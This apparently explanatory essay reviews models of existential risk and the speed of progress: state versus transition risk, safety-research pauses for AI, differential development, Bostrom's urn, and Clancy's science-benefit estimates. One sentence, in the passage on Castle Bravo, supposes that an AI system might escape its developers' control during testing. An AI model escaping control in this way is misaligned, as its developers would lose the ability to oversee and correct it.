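Turchin had noticed some of the problems by 2021. He wrote that the earliest predictions, for 2021 and 2022, had clearly been wrong. He also revisited a forecast by V. Shakirov, who had extended a trend in image recognition and concluded that general AI could arrive between 2021 and 2026. The error rate on the standard test kept falling and reached 1.2% in 2020, lower than the human rate. But general AI had not arrived, because recognising pictures turned out to be a separate problem.

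Turchin's broad expectation that AI would become extremely capable in the 2020s has held up much better than the trends he used to reach it. He quotes an estimate that matching people would take about two million times as much computing as training GPT-3 did in 2020. At the old doubling time, this would have been available in 2027, though Turchin thought the cost would delay it until the 2030s. By 2025, the largest known training run had used only about 1,600 times as much computing as GPT-3. Yet in late 2026, the leading models could complete software tasks that take a person about a working week. Computing grew more slowly than the curve implied, but developers also needed less of it than expected. These two errors partly cancelled out by luck, so the forecast's relative success is not a reason to trust the method.

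A forecast that dangerous AI has a 10% chance of arriving before 2030 is harder to check. Its failure to arrive would be unsurprising, since the forecast gives that a 90% chance, but if it did arrive, someone who had given it a 60% chance would have been closer. The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence, because Turchin estimated when people would be able to cause one, not when they would do so. He points out that global nuclear war has been possible for decades without happening.

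## Danger from having a technology and danger from developing it

Each year that nuclear weapons exist adds to the chance of a global nuclear war. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of danger state risk, because it lasts as long as a civilisation stays in a vulnerable state. He contrasts it with transition risk, or step risk, which comes from developing or introducing a new technology. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives the first superintelligent AI as an example. The risk would rise steeply when developers created it and then stop rising, either because a catastrophe had happened or because a well-behaved superintelligence could prevent other catastrophes.

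The distinction matters because faster progress may raise this year's hazard rate and still lower cumulative risk, if it shortens the dangerous period enough.

### Moving faster through the same levels

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with pure state risk, where the hazard rate $\delta$ depends only on the level of technology $A$. They define technology broadly enough to include vaccines as well as the ability to engineer a pathogen, so a higher level can be either more or less dangerous. Since technology passes through each level only once, cumulative risk can be added up level by level instead of year by year:

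$$X = \int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt = \int_{A_0}^\infty \delta(A)\,\frac{1}{\dot A}\,dA$$

Here $\dot A$ is the rate of progress at level $A$, so $1/\dot A$ is the time a civilisation spends at that level per unit of progress. Doubling the rate halves both that time and the risk at that level.

Suppose a civilisation has to pass through three levels, with hazards of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.1% a year, before it is safe. If it spends twenty years at each, its cumulative risk is 0.1 and its chance of catastrophe is 9.5%. If it spends ten years at each, the chance is 4.9%. Yet in the fifteenth year the faster civilisation faces three times the hazard of the slower one, so anyone who compared them that year would think the faster one was in more danger.

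The gain in technology has to last. A civilisation that jumped to a more dangerous level for a year and then fell back to its old path would face the extra danger without skipping any part of that path.

If the hazard rate falls too slowly for long-run survival to be possible, a permanent acceleration of progress can sometimes change that, but a temporary burst can't. Suppose the hazard rate is 1% a year divided by $A$. If $A$ grows as $1+t$, where $t$ is in years, the hazard rate falls to 0.01% a year after 99 years, but the cumulative risk still grows without limit. If $A$ grows as $(1+t)^2$, the cumulative risk never exceeds 0.01, and the civilisation has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe forever.

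### Standing still

A civilisation that stops at a level of technology with any constant hazard will eventually suffer a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then than now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and biological hazards of the following century again. If the world were returned to 1924 enough times, one of those repeated centuries would presumably end in catastrophe.

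In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader of an early draft objected that if growth stopped for a thousand years, the hazard rate would at first drop almost to zero, because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. That is correct if most of today's danger is transition risk. The remaining state risk might be small. McAleese adds up the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for natural disasters, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics, and gets about 0.003% a year. At that rate, the risk of catastrophe would be 3% over a thousand years of stagnation and would take 23,000 years to reach 50%.

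The 0.003% is probably too low, because McAleese counts engineered pathogens as a transition risk. Ord puts the risk from them at 1 in 30 this century, and the ability to make them would remain after research stopped. If just a tenth of that risk persisted as state risk, the total would double. Even so, stagnation would take a very long time to become as dangerous as some of the alternatives.

A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests that humanity may be at the foot of a mountain of risk, and that if the peak is high enough, it might be better to stay there than to hurry over. If crossing carries a cumulative risk of 0.5, or a 39% chance of catastrophe, stagnation with a risk of 0.003% a year would take nearly 17,000 years to accumulate as much. Someone who mainly cares about the next few thousand years should therefore choose stagnation, but someone who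 wants humanity to last indefinitely should still choose to cross, since stagnation offers no chance of that.

### Protection that keeps its own schedule

The benefit of moving faster depends on everything that affects the danger moving faster together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which it doesn't:

$$\delta_t = A_t x_t, \qquad x_t = (1+t)^{-2}$$

Here $x$ represents policies and tools that make the world steadily safer but take a fixed time to develop, however fast other technology advances. International institutions might be an example if trust between governments takes decades to build.

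If the hazard rate starts at 1% a year and $A$ grows as $(1+t)^{0.5}$, the cumulative risk never exceeds 0.02 and the civilisation has a 98% chance of surviving. If $A$ instead grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the chance of surviving is zero. The hazard rate falls every year in both cases, and in the second it reaches 0.1% after 99 years, but it falls too slowly to stop the cumulative risk from growing without limit. The chance of catastrophe reaches 50% within about 1,270 years. As in the model where dangerous actors multiply, the outcome depends on whether protection keeps up.

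### How wealth could bring the danger down

Protection may instead speed up with growth, because richer societies can afford more of it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this with a planner who decides each year how much of society's possible consumption to give up for safety. The sacrifice could be money spent on detecting pandemics, or a ban on a profitable but risky industry. If $x$ is the share of possible consumption that people keep, the hazard rate is:

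$$\delta = \bar\delta A^{\alpha} x^{\beta}$$

In the simulation, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard, while halving $x$ cuts it by three quarters. A society whose technology has doubled can therefore halve its hazard by keeping its old standard of living and spending the whole gain on safety.

A poor society won't do this, because extra consumption is worth a great deal to it and it has less to lose. It adopts dangerous technologies as they arrive, so the hazard rate rises. As people get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and staying alive is worth more, so they eventually give up some consumption for safety and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have described in pollution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence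 of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the same mechanism in earlier models by Aschenbrenner and the economist Charles Jones, where a society that becomes rich enough will "pivot to safety".

How far the hazard falls depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as consumption grows. When consumption doubles, the value of an additional dollar falls by a factor of $2^\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is greater than 1, the hazard rate eventually shrinks exponentially and survival is possible. If it is 1 or less, the hazard falls too slowly or levels off above zero, and catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set $\gamma$ to 1.5, a standard estimate in economics. The planner doesn't have to care much about distant generations, since the simulation discounts the future by 2% a year.

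The simulation starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and sets the hazard rate in 2024 at about 0.1% a year, a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. The hazard rises until about 2049 and then declines. The probability of survival from 2024 onwards is about 65%. A sudden leap that put technology ten years ahead would skip the danger of one decade:

$$\Delta X = -0.001\int_0^{10} e^{0.02t}\,dt \approx -0.011$$

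The leap raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small because the simulated hazard declines slowly, eventually by only 0.4% a year, and less than a tenth of the remaining cumulative risk comes before the hazard peaks. Permanently cutting the hazard rate by 10% would add nearly three percentage points. The calculation assumes the leap itself is harmless. A 1.1% chance that it causes a catastrophe would cancel the benefit.

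The 65% is an illustration, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the simulation's values to make the curve easy to see. Under their formulas, long-run survival with these values requires technology to grow faster than the fifth power of time. If technology grew by the same absolute amount every year, it would keep improving, but people would become rich too slowly to make the world safe.

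### Doubts about the planner

Real governments may not respond as the planner does. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly one dollar in every 800,000 of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates the effort, because it omits the cost of regulation and work aimed mainly at smaller disasters. But they cite an argument by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that present policy is far from optimal, even for people who discount the future at conventional rates.

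Wealth may not prevent the most dangerous failures. One commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argues that fear of being conquered can drive spending on weapons and other dangerous technology at any level of consumption. Two rich countries in an arms race may each want safety and still make the world more dangerous. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of growth and AI risk, adds that people may recognise the danger too late. If developers have already fixed the values of a very powerful AI by then, later generations can't remove the danger by spending more on safety.

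Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of acceleration. They also deny that their results are an argument against regulation, since much of the benefit comes from reaching strict regulation sooner. Retellings can easily leave out this point. For example, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article for business readers, concludes from their work that people can't eliminate risk by waiting and have to outrun it. In the model, people outrun it only if they use their new wealth to restrain dangerous technology.

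### Danger that depends on speed

For transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on the rate of progress, raised to a power $\zeta$ (zeta):

$$\delta = \bar\delta A^{\alpha} \dot A^{\zeta} x^{\beta}$$

Suppose a civilisation goes through some stretch of progress twice as fast, with the same safety policy. Its hazard rate is $2^\zeta$ times as high, but the stretch takes half as long, so the risk of the whole stretch changes by a factor of $2^{\zeta-1}$:

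| $\zeta$ | Hazard rate at double speed | Time taken | Risk over the stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | half | 0.71 times |
| 1 | 2 times | half | unchanged |
| 2 | 4 times | half | 2 times |

The hazard rate is higher in all three rows, but the overall danger is higher only in the last. A value of 2 might describe experiments that become more dangerous when many happen at once, for instance because inspectors can't keep up or because two new technologies interact in a way nobody has had time to study. A value below 1 would mean that simultaneous experiments are safer than the same experiments in sequence.

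Jones's 2016 "Russian roulette" model corresponds to $\zeta = 1$. Each new technology carries a fixed risk, like a pull of the trigger, regardless of when it is developed. A civilisation can therefore reduce its risk by stopping, but not by moving more slowly towards the same final level. Jones finds that if $\gamma$ is greater than 1, a civilisation should develop technology up to a certain level and then halt.

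Jones applied a similar model to AI in 2024. According to the newsletter article *AI acceleration*, he found that even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction for people with a typical dislike of risk. They might accept more risk if AI could also lengthen their lives. In these models, the speed of development doesn't affect the total danger, so the question is how much danger to accept for the benefits.

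Complete stagnation is the safest option when all the danger is transition risk, but slow progress isn't necessarily the next safest. If $\zeta$ is below 1, a civilisation that will eventually develop every technology faces less risk if it develops them faster.

Acceleration looks even better if a planner responds to the danger. Once society has begun spending on safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as $\zeta$ is below $1 + \beta/(\gamma-1)$, which is 5 with the simulation's values for $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Faster progress raises the hazard rate, which prompts the planner to spend more on safety, and that spending protects against every experiment under way. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases, for example, costs the same whether two laboratories or twenty are running dangerous experiments.

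This result is fragile. Protective equipment that each laboratory must buy for itself doesn't become cheaper when experiments coincide, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their formula overstates the savings. The higher limit also applies only after society has started paying for safety. Before that, acceleration raises the danger whenever $\zeta$ is above 1, and the present falls in that period in the simulation.

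### The safest speed

Most civilisations would face both kinds of danger. Suppose the state hazard is $h$ a year and the transition hazard is $kv^2$, where $v$ is the speed of progress and today's speed is 1. A unit of progress takes $1/v$ years, so the risk it brings is:

$$\frac{h + kv^2}{v} = \frac{h}{v} + kv$$

Faster progress shrinks the first term and enlarges the second, and their total is smallest at $v = \sqrt{h/k}$. If the two hazards are equal today, the present speed is the safest, and doubling or halving it would raise the risk of each unit of progress by a quarter. If state risk is four times as large as transition risk, the safest speed is twice today's. With McAleese's figure of 0.003% for state risk and a transition hazard of 0.1%, the safest speed is about a sixth of today's.

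A newer version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, from December 2025, reaches a similar but more general conclusion. According to a passage quoted by 2PM, the safest growth rate can be finite when the hazard rises more than proportionally with the speed of experimentation, but it is above zero as long as there is any state risk. They add that this rate "may easily be high", but whether it is depends on the ratio of state risk to transition risk, for which there are only rough guesses. Their claim that the safest speed is usually positive is better supported than any claim that it is higher than today's.

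### Whether the danger will ever fall

All the arguments for hurrying through a dangerous period assume that the period will end. The astronomer Carl Sagan called it the "time of perils", in which a civilisation has learned how to destroy itself but not yet how to limit that power. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that there is little evidence that the danger will pass, although people who think the present risk is very high must believe it will if they also expect a long future. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, humanity could expect only about four more centuries.

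Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils, according to a forum summary of his paper, but he objects to the version that Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020. That model ties risk to consumption, whereas the worst dangers plausibly come from technology itself. If so, a society could become willing to consume less without becoming much safer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their newer model avoids this problem, and in it the hazard does rise directly with technology. But the model still assumes that $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, so that a society can always lower its hazard by spending the gains from new technology on safety. If $\beta$ is smaller, every advance creates more danger than those gains can remove, and catastrophe is certain unless consumption falls to zero. The earlier version needed a similar assumption. According to a comment on Thorstad's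 post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, that version's main assumptions are that safety research reduces risk exponentially and does so quickly enough. Aschenbrenner wrote that catastrophe might otherwise be impossible to avert. The newer model addresses Thorstad's objection about consumption, but nobody has shown that safety measures will keep outpacing the dangers of technologies that don't exist yet.

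If the hazard rate never falls far enough, the chance of long-run survival is already zero, so faster progress can't lower it, though it can bring catastrophe sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that a civilisation that stopped at a low level of technology might have a tiny hazard rate and last a very long time, while rapid growth could quickly take it to a permanently higher rate.

The forum essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* gives another reason to expect the danger to fall. It replies to Thorstad that superintelligent AI isn't a risk humanity would run again in every century. Either superintelligence is impossible, or people develop it and survive, or they develop it and don't survive. A benign superintelligence might then remove other dangers too, though it would have to do so permanently. This makes a long future more plausible, but it doesn't justify hurrying towards superintelligence,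 because the danger is in the transition.

### What an earlier end would cost

The chance of survival doesn't measure how long people live before a catastrophe or how good their lives are. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord (2024) considers what would happen if all kinds of progress moved a year ahead of schedule. If humanity ends on a fixed date, perhaps because of an asteroid, people lose a year at today's quality of life and gain a year at the probably much higher quality of life at the end. If humanity ends because of something it invents, the invention also comes a year earlier, so people lose a year at today's quality of life without gaining one at the end.

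If life is worth 1 a year today and 10 a year at the end, advancing progress by a year gains 9 if the end date is fixed and loses 1 if the end also comes a year earlier. A 10% chance that the date is fixed is therefore enough to break even. Ord thinks such arguments might still justify advancing progress, but he doesn't say which kind of end is more likely. He objects that historians can show how much progress has improved people's lives without learning anything about whether it also brings forward humanity's extinction. He stresses that he isn't arguing that progress is bad or that stagnation would be better.

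Ord's argument changes the meaning of Jones's result. When $\zeta$ is 1, faster progress leaves the probability of catastrophe unchanged, but any catastrophe comes sooner, so people lose the years they would otherwise have had before it.

With state risk, moving a year ahead also skips a year of danger. Ord allows in his chapter *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that this could make advancing progress worthwhile again. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, skipping a year saves a thousandth of the expected value of the future but loses one year at today's quality. That is worthwhile if the future is worth more than 1,000 such years, or more than 33,000 at a hazard of 0.003%. Many people who worry about extinction expect a future far longer than that, but Thorstad's doubts about whether the danger will fall are also reasons to doubt that expectation.

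Some people defend growth by arguing that societies become unstable without it. Ord finds this plausible but points out that it doesn't show faster growth is always better. If the world is most stable when the economy grows by 3% to 5% a year, speeding up growth would be good at 2% but might be bad at 5%.

### Time for safety work on AI

The main argument against developing AI quickly is that it leaves less time to learn how to control powerful systems. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers this by about one percentage point. If these guesses are right, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as the 0.003% of state risk it adds.

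A stronger reason for haste is that a safe superintelligence could help humanity survive other new technologies. Using Ord's estimates, McAleese puts the combined risk from engineered pandemics and other human-made transition risks at about 8% this century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. If the 8% is spread evenly over the century, it adds less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, so on these figures delaying superintelligence still reduces the total risk. The conclusion would change if another very dangerous technology were about to arrive, or if safety research achieved much less than McAleese assumes.

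*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) separates the effects of slowing down AI research. It adds state risk, because people spend longer with each generation of AI. It leaves the transition risk of each advance unchanged, as in Jones's models. But it also gives safety knowledge more months to grow before the next advance. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, combines these effects in one formula:

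$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the hazard rate, $F$ is the capability of the best AI, $h$ is the state hazard, $k$ is the transition hazard per unit of capability, and $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. Slowing down could only add risk if $S$ were left out, but with $S$ included the extra time is useful, because what researchers learn now also protects people from later, more capable systems.

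Gan's scenario covers the 18 months between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at virtually every intellectual task. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that rushing through this period would carry a 75% risk of catastrophe, and that requiring companies to demonstrate safety would reduce the risk to 40%. Gan treats the requirement as a year's pause at the start and calculates that, to achieve this reduction, a month of safety research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard.

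A company could do better than waiting. In Gan's scenario, it uses all its computing power for safety research for the first year. Since its computing power quadruples in that time, it can then develop AI at the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. The risk falls to 8%, even if research is only 69% as productive as Gan's main estimate. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

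These percentages depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and other forecasters put the danger from AI much lower. Gan also points out that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research. But an early pause could reduce the total risk even if research were far less productive than Gan estimates. The hazard at the start is only about 0.2% a month. If rushing carries a 75% risk, a short pause therefore reduces the total risk as long as a month of research removes more than 0.17% of the later hazard, about a fiftieth of Gan's estimate. A lower overall risk wouldn't change this threshold, because Gan's formula scales the initial hazard down with it.

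A late pause is much more dangerous. By the end of the 18 months, the state hazard alone has reached about 0.6 a month, so stopping for a month just before completion would carry a more than 40% chance of catastrophe. There would also be almost no later danger for the extra knowledge to reduce, because Gan assumes that the danger is over once the final system is complete.

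## Which technologies advance and how fast protection follows

The models of state and transition risk mostly treat technology as a single quantity that rises faster or slower, which leaves out the order in which inventions arrive. One civilisation might have good vaccines and disease detection before anyone can engineer a pathogen, while another might be able to engineer pathogens before it has those defences.

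Suppose a civilisation makes ten inventions, one every two years. Five are dangerous tools, and each of the other five makes one of those tools harmless. Until its protection exists, each tool adds 0.1% a year to the hazard rate. The chance of catastrophe then depends on the order:

| Order of inventions | Time each tool goes unprotected | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All protections first | none | 0% |
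| Each tool, then its protection | 2 years | 1.0% |
| All tools first | 10 years | 4.9% |

Counting inventions would give the same pace in all three cases. If the tools all come first, doubling the speed of everything lowers the chance of catastrophe from 4.9% to 2.5%. Having each protection directly follow its tool lowers it to 1.0%, even at the original speed.

### Differential technological development

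Speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones is called differential technological development. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), argues that this can help even if people will eventually develop every possible technology. Ideally the protection comes before the dangerous technology, but if it comes after, a shorter delay leaves less time for something to go wrong. He would encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks and discourage research on laser isotope separation, which could let a country enrich uranium in a smaller plant with less energy. In his view, slightly cheaper nuclear power wouldn't make up for easier access to bombs.

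Governments have used climate policy to bring forward low-emission technologies. In *Risk-sensitive innovation*, Sandbrink (2024) proposes doing something similar for synthetic biology and AI, by delaying technologies that add risk and advancing defences, safety features and safer substitutes. This requires being able to foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives, which Sandbrink finds is sometimes possible.

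Markets alone won't develop technologies in the right order. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) points out that much of safety is a public good, so companies supply too little of it. A firm that builds a sensor for new viruses protects millions of people who never pay for it. Nielsen suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others, perhaps with an "AI danger tax" modelled on carbon taxes.

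The main objection is that many technologies serve both attack and defence. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He thought attempts to keep military science apart from open science succeed for perhaps half a decade. Clancy replies that even a few years could be very valuable if AI is about to transform society. In the example with ten inventions, bringing every protection forward by five years would halve the risk in the case where the tools come first.

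The objection is strongest for basic research. A cheaper way to grow viruses would help both vaccine makers and attackers, so a regulator who delayed it would delay the protection along with the danger. The objection is weaker for finished products, since a network that tests sewage for new diseases is of little use to an attacker. Even there, changing the order in which technologies arrive only provides more time. Bostrom warns that this can't solve the problem if protection against some weapon is permanently much harder to develop than the weapon.

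### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and nobody has drawn a black one so far.

Bostrom's main example is a different history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in today's money. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too. Once it was public, a few people among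 billions would have used it, and governments would have had to confiscate glass and batteries or lose cities.

Physicists in 1933 did not know which of these worlds they lived in. Any measure of the pace of physics, such as the number of papers published, would have been the same in either one until the first explosion. The energy needed to destroy a city doesn't show how hard it is to destroy one either. Nielsen calculates that electricity with the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000.

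A discovery like this could matter more than decades of average progress, and a long record without one is weak evidence that none will happen. If one important invention in a thousand were this dangerous, a civilisation would still have a 37% chance of making a thousand important inventions without encountering a dangerous one.

The size of the danger is just as uncertain. Bostrom suggests that if a new technology let an ordinary person kill at least a million people, the number they could kill might be about equally likely to be a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. For this reason, he thinks halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would reduce the risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%. In Shovelain and Turchin's model, where each actor adds the same small danger, halving the number of actors would halve the hazard rate.

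Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and restraining states. He doesn't claim to know that the urn contains a black ball. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Neither has to be an existential catastrophe, so the hypothesis could be true even if humanity would always recover.

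Defenders of rapid progress answer that a ball's colour depends on what people have already drawn. An engineered virus might be black in a world without vaccines and grey in a world that can produce a new vaccine in weeks. Nielsen similarly argues that whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends on people's immune systems as well as on the laws of physics. Defenders argue that if every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn, people should draw quickly and many at a time so that the antidotes come out sooner.

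Drawing several balls at once helps very little. Imagine an urn of 100 balls with one black ball and one antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes out before the antidote half the time. If they draw two at a time, this happens 49.5% of the time. Drawing faster helps more because it shortens the wait for the antidote, but only if civilisation can survive that wait. The argument also works only if every black ball has an antidote, and Bostrom thinks there may never be one for nuclear weapons.

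The urn is also misleading because nobody could practise differential technological development if the colour of each ball were a complete surprise. Bostrom therefore suggests imagining that the balls have textures that hint at their colours. Nielsen describes a planet where there would be no such hints. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, so fire is almost unknown, and its sand is made of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. A strong spark and a little oxygen could start a fire that spread across the surface, because burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. The inhabitants would have no reason to fear this until they understood the chemistry, and from then on anyone could start such a fire.

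### The pacing problem

Even when people recognise a danger, they need time to respond. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) describe the "pacing problem", the difficulty that law and other institutions have in keeping up with new technology. Developers know more about their products than regulators do, and technology companies can pay more for talented staff. Industry groups lobby to keep rules that benefit them, which delays new policies. Regulators also face the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, and by the time they are clear, the technology is expensive and difficult to change. Clarke and Whittlestone give the example of deaths caused by unregulated power lines in New York in the late nineteenth century.

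Clarke and Whittlestone expect faster science to make the problem worse. But it would not do so if institutions sped up equally, which is why the gap between danger and protection may be a better indicator than speed. A simple way to express it is:

$$n = \frac{L}{D}$$

The number of doublings before protection arrives is $n = L/D$, where $L$ is the time between the arrival of a dangerous ability and a safeguard that works, and $D$ is the ability's doubling time. With a two-year lag, the time horizon of the leading AI models, which doubles about every 3.6 months, would grow roughly a hundredfold before the safeguard was ready. The number of industrial robots, which doubles every eight years, would grow by 19%. If the lag and the doubling time both halved, $n$ would stay the same.

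To measure the lag, researchers could list specific dangerous abilities, such as making a particular virus from mail-order DNA. For each one, they would record when people outside a few top laboratories first had it and when a safeguard against it first passed a practical test. The date of a law is a poor substitute, because a law may not work. Researchers could better test DNA screening by ordering harmless fragments of a dangerous genome and counting how many suppliers noticed.

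The average must include gaps that are still open. Suppose institutions closed four gaps after two years each and have left a fifth open for thirty. The four closed gaps average two years, but all five average 7.6 years, and the five-gap average rises every year until someone closes the fifth. Researchers would also have to judge which gaps matter most, since a missing rule for delivery robots and a missing vaccine are hardly comparable. They could list only dangers that somebody had thought of, so the inhabitants of Nielsen's planet would have measured no gap.

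### Invention and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society will have more time to adjust to AI than the speed of research suggests. *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes four stages: the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, early adoption of those products, and society's adaptation to them. For example, a language model is an invention, and a code editor that uses it is a product. Narayanan sees a big gap between models and products, and says that evaluations of a model don't show whether products built on it are useful.

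Adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to change how they work. Buying more chips can't speed this up, according to a review of Narayanan and Kapoor's work published in Jotwell, an online law journal. On this view, the best AI models may double in capability without changing people's lives much that year. According to the review, Narayanan and Kapoor also think it is too early for laws against catastrophic harm from highly advanced AI, because such laws would probably aim at the wrong targets.

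*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts several of their points about slow adoption, including the gap between a system's capability and its reliability. It objects that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. That change could happen gradually, so the objection applies more to the word "normal" than to the claim that people will have time to adapt.

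A more serious problem is that some dangers don't depend on wide adoption. Clancy estimates that scientific research takes about 20 years to produce technology in rich countries, and another 54 years for that technology to reach the average person in the world. Global life expectancy in 2019, for instance, was about the same as life expectancy in the United States in 1976. An engineered virus could spread worldwide in weeks or months. Slow adoption therefore delays most of the benefits of new technology, including many protections, but doesn't slow the virus.

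An experiment can also do harm before anyone has a product to sell. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had misjudged one of the reactions. Bostrom uses the test to argue that when scientists calculate that an experiment has almost no chance of destroying the world, a mistake in the calculation is a bigger worry than extraordinary bad luck. Similarly, an AI system might escape its developers' control during testing, before it has any customers.

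Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger for dangers that require many users, such as a gradual loss of human skills or businesses' growing dependence on unreliable software. It also applies to some weapons for a while. Bostrom notes that a dangerous biological technique might at first need expert knowledge and special equipment, so laboratories could screen the few people able to use it while others worked on more lasting protection. In such cases, the speed of adoption is a reasonable guide to how much time is left, but it gives no warning of a laboratory accident.

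### Faster science and engineered pandemics

Clancy tries to measure the benefits and dangers of faster science on the same scale. He compares a world in which science continues as usual with one in which it stops for a year. The extra year of science eventually makes people richer and healthier, but it also brings the "time of perils" forward by a year. In his model, that period begins when small groups can make viruses deadlier than natural ones. He leaves out dangers from AI itself.

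He introduces the model with a parent who can delay the time of perils by a year. If $d$ is the added chance of dying in each dangerous year, the delay spares the parent's child a risk of $d$. The child's death would also prevent the birth of a grandchild, so if each life is worth $U$, the expected cost of the extra dangerous year is $2dU$. But the delay also costs the grandchild a year's worth of scientific progress. Clancy estimates that this progress would have improved the grandchild's life by $x$ = 0.125% through higher income and $y$ = 0.261% through better health. The year of science is worth having if:

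$$2dU < (x+y)U$$

The break-even value of $d$ is about 0.2% a year. In his full models, which cover the whole population, it is 0.13% or 0.15%, depending on how science affects health.

Clancy then derives estimates of the danger from the 2022 forecasting tournament. They imply that the time of perils would begin around 2037. The results below use his more realistic model of health:

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
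|---|---|---|
| Added risk of death per person, per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Benefit of $1 spent on science, relative to giving it to someone who earns $50,000 | 68 times | 48 times |
| Added risk of extinction per year | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Value of the future above which a pause is better | 19,000 years | 95 years |

The first two rows leave out extinction. Both groups' estimates of added deaths are well below the break-even level, so the benefits of science clearly outweigh the harms. Even at the experts' estimate, equivalent to an extra pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 was in 2021 every two and a half years, the added deaths offset less than a third of the benefit.

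The risk of extinction can reverse this conclusion because extinction would also destroy the long-run future. The last row expresses the value of that future in years of the present population's welfare. On the experts' figures, the net benefit of a year of science is about eight days of that welfare. A 1 in 4,375 chance of losing the future outweighs those eight days if the future is worth more than about 95 years, and many people would value it far more. On the superforecasters' figures, a pause is better only if the future is worth more than 19,000 years.

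Faster science might also reduce the danger, but the reduction would have to be fairly large to offset an earlier start to the time of perils. In Clancy's model, that period lasts about 50 years on average, so starting it a year earlier adds about 2% to the exposure. A programme that sped up science by a year would therefore have to make every later year about 2% safer. Clancy estimates that a year of science normally reduces ordinary risks of death by only about 0.26%.

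### How strong the evidence on extinction is

Despite these numbers, Clancy finds only weak evidence that faster science meaningfully raises the risk of extinction. One reason is that he gives the superforecasters a 75% chance of being closer to the truth. In the tournament, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to estimate a lower risk of extinction. Participants who worried more about AI also worried more about unrelated risks. The most worried third gave a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster such as an asteroid would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with 0.01% for the least worried third. Clancy suspects that pessimists are more likely to become specialists in catastrophe.

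Clancy also thinks it may be too late for a pause to help. An attacker may need only better AI to use discoveries that biologists have already published. If so, pausing basic science would delay cures without delaying the danger. He puts the chance of this at 50% if the experts are right about the size of the risk.

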